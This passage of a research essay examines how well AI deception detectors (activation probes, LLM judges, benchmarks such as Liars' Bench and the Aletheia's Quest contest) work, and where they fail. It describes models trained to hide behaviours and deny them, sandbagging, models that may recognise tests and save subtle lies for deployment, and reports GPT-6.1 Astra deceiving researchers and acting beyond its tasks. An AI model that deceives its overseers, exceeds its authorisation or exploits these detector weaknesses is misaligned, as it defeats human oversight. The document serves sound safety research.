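Here the h values are the activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the standard method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Researchers tell the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, then insert the same reply after either instruction, such as "The blue whale is the…". The probe learns to tell which instruction preceded the reply. Because the reply stops before it becomes true or false, the probe can't simply learn to recognise false statements. In use, the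 probe averages its scores over an answer and flags the answer if the average exceeds a threshold.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a probe of this kind caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging only 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* (2026). They could reproduce the figure only by copying an apparent error in the published code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score of each answer. When they corrected the threshold, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers in a role-play test. The correction must have raised the threshold, so the original probably flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers.

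The same probes also raise false alarms on harmless falsehoods. *Position* (2026) tested them on sarcasm, games that ask for wrong answers only, and requests to recite or translate someone else's deceptive line, and often found high false alarm rates. In an example from Natarajan and colleagues, a model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. It answered a question about software faults truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

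### Liars' Bench and the wording of a denial

Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on many kinds of lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 72,863 lies and honest answers in seven datasets, all written by four openly available models or versions of them trained to lie. On most datasets, probes trained on pairs of instructions did little better than chance. A language model acting as judge did best overall. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors are especially likely to fail on a new type of lie when the conversation alone does not reveal the lie.

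In the hardest dataset, models lie by denying that they know the answers to hazardous questions, although other tests have shown that they do. The benchmark's main probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUC of 0.12 on this dataset, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. When Al Zami and colleagues trained a similar probe on a middle layer of the model, the AUC rose to 0.936.

Most of that improvement could come from wording. Of the 139 lies, 125 deny knowledge, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers do. A rule that flags every such denial would have an AUC of 0.916 without using any activations. Speech detectors could use pause length as a similar shortcut in ASVspoof 2021.

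Al Zami and colleagues removed the clue by comparing only lies and honest denials that had the same wording. They also built a new detector from questions the model could certainly answer and questions nobody could answer, inserting the same denial after each. The table compares its AUC with the level that only 2.5% of random detectors exceeded.

| Model | Detector built from known and unknowable questions | Level exceeded by 2.5% of random detectors |
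|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The activations of at least two of the models therefore seem to contain some evidence of what information the model has. But the lies and honest denials are answers to different questions, so the topic may account for part of the difference. The Gemma result is weak evidence because it is based on only 34 lies.

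### Kinds of lie absent from training

Detectors for fake speech and faces lose accuracy on generators they weren't trained on. For lie detectors, the nearest equivalent is a new kind of lie. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings, including flattery, deliberate underperformance and false accounts of the model's own reasoning. They then trained Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, using half the kinds of lie for training and the other half for testing.

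Training raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie it covered. On other kinds, the AUC was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model. A detector trained on one false claim of inability also worked on deliberately bad chess moves, which are superficially similar, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Adding more kinds of lie to the training data didn't help either, although more varied training data has often helped deepfake detectors.

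Larger models did much better without any special training. Qwen3-235B had an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 when asked about the lies. This result is encouraging, but a large model may be able to check many of the false statements against what it already knows.

Natarajan and colleagues found a similar pattern with probes. On ten collections of deceptive and honest answers, the standard probe's AUC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. Probes trained on part of the collection they were tested on reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So most of these lies were easy to detect with examples to learn from, as Müller, Evans and colleagues found for fake speech. Natarajan and colleagues recommend choosing a probe for the particular deception a developer fears, which requires the developer to know which kind to expect. But even when they picked the best specialised probe for each collection after seeing the results,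 the average AUC was only 0.797, compared with 0.689 for the standard probe.

Cooney and colleagues compared lies told on instruction with lies that a model had learned in training. They made 13 test models from two versions of Qwen. Each model had a hidden behaviour that it denied when asked. One kind had learned to treat the user as a woman. It used feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives 0.5.

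| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, instructed lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The reason for the fall differs between detectors. When Cooney and colleagues only instructed an ordinary model to hide what it knew about the user's gender, the first and third detectors were close to chance, so they evidently failed on this kind of secret however the model acquired it. The second still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests training weakened the signal it used.

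A judge that read the chain of thought did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But it had an advantage, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the chain of thought revealed the hidden belief. More encouragingly, in tests on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, though these tests covered only instructed lies.

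Lies that a model tells without being instructed to may be even harder to detect. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector that separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly. At its working threshold, it caught only 9% of spontaneous lies by an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those by a 70-billion-parameter model. The paper calls the missed lies subtle and doesn't take them as strong evidence that the detector is broken, but a developer relying on it would still have missed nearly all of them.

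*Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on English lies had an AUC of 1.0 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The models were small and had all lied on instruction, so the experiment doesn't show whether the probe would detect lies told for other reasons.

### A contest with one easy test

Aletheia's Quest, a contest held in July 2026, is the closest equivalent to ASVspoof. Nine independent teams prepared the data, and nineteen teams competed. Competitors could measure their progress during the contest on two practice sets, Iris and Notus, but the organisers ranked entries by average AUC on hidden test sets. EleutherAI took part, and its *aletheia retrospective* gives the results for three families of models, averaged here.

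| Detector | AUC on Iris | AUC on Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' judge | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Organisers' standard probe | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| EleutherAI, without activations | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI, with activations | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The organisers' judge had almost solved Iris before the contest began, but was close to chance on Notus. A developer who had seen only the Iris result would have trusted the judge far too much.

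EleutherAI's own method works partly by checking facts. A small judge model first answers the question itself, then breaks the suspect model's reply into claims and looks for false ones. To test how much a judge's knowledge helps, EleutherAI chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and attached the same "I don't know" reply to each. Three judges could still partly distinguish the false denials from the true ones, with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether the judge could answer the question itself predicted false denials better, with an AUC of about 0.82.

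The method works because language models are trained on much of the same text and so tend to learn the same things. It should work less well when the suspect model has learned more than the judge, which is likely when people use an older, trusted model to oversee a more capable one.

The hidden test sets appear to have been hard for most entries. Al Zami and colleagues later ran their own detectors on eight of the ten sets and compared the results with 30 published entries. A standard probe averaged 0.784, and only four entries did better. During practice, EleutherAI had reached 0.945 and the leading team about 0.97. After the contest, EleutherAI retested five of its probes on a wider range of data. Each one ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one dataset.

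### Thresholds and rare lies

Deception detectors can rank answers well and still fail at a threshold fixed in advance, as many ASVspoof 5 entries did. After Al Zami and colleagues moved the probe to the middle layer, it had an AUC of 0.936 on false denials of knowledge but caught none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold. In Cooney and colleagues' experiment, the standard probe still had an AUC of 0.75 on trained lies, but its balanced accuracy was 0.52.

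Rescaling the scores largely fixed the problem in ASVspoof 5, but it would help less here. Al Zami and colleagues also set a separate threshold for each dataset, so that exactly 1% of that dataset's honest answers raised an alarm. Even with these thresholds, none of their six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies from any of the four models.

The base rate matters as much here as it does for telephone calls. The table shows how often an alarm would be correct for a detector that catches 47% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers.

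| Share of answers that are lies | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in many tests | 98% |
| 1% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 4.5% |

These shares of lies are only illustrations. Four of the larger models lied in 20% to 42% of cases in settings that Hopkins and colleagues designed to produce lies, so these figures are little evidence of how often models lie in ordinary use. The false alarm rate can also change. FAR.AI, a research organisation, warns in its summary of *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* that unfamiliar data can cause a detector to flag too many honest answers for anyone to review.

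Unlike a bank, which must decide about each call, a developer may only need to know whether a model tends to deceive, and can get around the problem by testing the same model thousands of times. The detector in the table would raise about 100 alarms in 10,000 answers from an entirely honest model. It would raise about 330 if the model lied in 5% of its answers, far more than chance could explain. This works only if the false alarm rate stays near 1% on the new questions and the detector responds to the kind of lie the model tells, because testing more answers would not help with lies it can't distinguish from honest answers.

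### Advantages that developers have

An AI developer has access to the whole model, whereas a bank never sees the software that made a fake voice. The developer can record activations, read the chain of thought, ask the same question in many ways and compare each version with the previous one. A developer who finds deception can also retrain the model, which no bank can do to a fraudster's voice generator.

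Developers also face no market of outside attackers who switch methods or targets when a detector improves. A model can deceive even if nobody outside the developer gains from it, and new forms of deception are most likely to appear when the developer changes the model. The developer knows when that happens and can delay release until it has finished testing, whereas a bank has to deal with a new generator as soon as criminals start using it.

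Because these advantages are large, the delay between a new fake and a retrained detector is a poor guide to detecting deception by AI systems. Some adversarial pressure remains, since a model rewarded for passing a detector may learn to pass it without becoming honest.

### Uncertain labels

The organisers of ASVspoof know which recordings are fake because they made the fakes. To label an AI system's output as deceptive, a researcher has to establish what the model believes and sometimes what it is trying to achieve. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence.

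Behaviour can mislead without being planned. A stick insect's shape deceives predators, and a model trained to give wrong answers after a trigger phrase may be responding automatically. A detector that catches such responses may miss a model that reasons about what its overseers will believe.

Role-play also makes deception harder to identify. In one example from MASK, a widely used honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave false assurances, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. The answer would count as dishonest on MASK, though the model may not have been trying to fool anyone.

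Instructions can also change what a model appears to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get a different answer from it. They think Gemini had probably adopted the new identity, in which case its statements were not lies.

These problems affect the data researchers use. When Hopkins and colleagues had another model review their labels with full information, about a quarter changed. Cooney and colleagues ran an automated check on one Liars' Bench dataset, which tests whether models give wrong answers to hazardous questions. The check disagreed with the answer marked correct in 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. A model's own confession can also be wrong. The ordinary version of Llama 3.3, which nobody had trained to hide anything, falsely confessed on 4 of 22 questions,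 including one about whether it had a hidden objective.

Cooney and colleagues point out that proving a model is lying is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some other method has already exposed, so the best-hidden lies never enter a benchmark. Speech researchers don't have this problem, because they know which recordings in a test are fake even when the fakes are perfect.

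### Models that recognise a test

A capable model may behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas a cloned voice recording is the same in a benchmark as on a telephone line. Smith and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the instructions from MASK and asked it to guess their author's job. It often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer, answers it seldom gave for instructions from real users. Being asked may have led the model to consider who wrote the instructions, so this does not prove that it recognises tests unprompted.

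Cooney and colleagues suggest that a model might tell easily detected lies during a test and save subtler ones for deployment, which would make the detector's measured error rate too low. They knew of no study of this in lie detection. If it happened, a larger test would only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. Gangwar (2026) reports that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. The News International (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, says the model was due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and could do more complex work with less human help. Moon (2026) also reports the cancellation, citing *The New York Times*.

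Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One examined whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other examined how it reported its own actions.

The case shows that tests can find deceptive behaviour in a leading model and that the result can stop a release despite commercial reasons to go ahead. These reports don't attribute the finding to a probe, so the case isn't evidence that probes work. A developer can check a model's report of its actions against a log of what it did without deciding what the model believed, much as someone can verify a caller by phoning back on a known number.

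One success also doesn't show how often such tests miss deception. The public hears when a test stops a release, but if a test misses deception, there may be nothing to report.

### What a forecaster can use

The lesson that applies best to AI deception is to discount results on familiar examples. In Hopkins and colleagues' experiment, the detector lost about half its advantage over guessing when tested on new kinds of lie. In Cooney and colleagues' experiment, the three detectors in the table lost between a third and almost three-quarters of theirs. Open deepfake detectors lost about nine-tenths when Chandra and colleagues tested them on material from the internet. The table applies these losses to a detector with an AUC of 0.95 on familiar lies.

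| Share of advantage over guessing lost | Forecast AUC on an unfamiliar kind of lie |
|---|---|
| One-third | 0.80 |
| Half | 0.73 |
| Nine-tenths | 0.55 |

The middle row is a reasonable starting point for a detector trained on examples of lies. It may be too pessimistic for a large model acting as judge when the lies contradict well-known facts, and too optimistic for spontaneous lies. A forecaster can also reuse the forward test's method by saving a detector and its threshold now, then trying them on lies from models released later.

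The pace of change in the impersonation record doesn't carry over to deception by AI systems. Liars' Bench (2025) and Aletheia's Quest (2026) contain different lies, so drawing a trend through their results would repeat the mistake of extrapolating from the speech contests of 2015 and 2019. Attack prices have no clear equivalent, because a model doesn't decide whether a lie is worth paying for. Fraud losses have no equivalent either. A company eventually notices missing money, but a model's false statement about its own aims might not cause a measurable loss.

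A low error rate on known lies also isn't enough to be confident that a model is hiding nothing. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors may be useful alongside other ways of examining a model, but are far from being able to show, for example, that a model is at least 95% likely not to have a particular goal.
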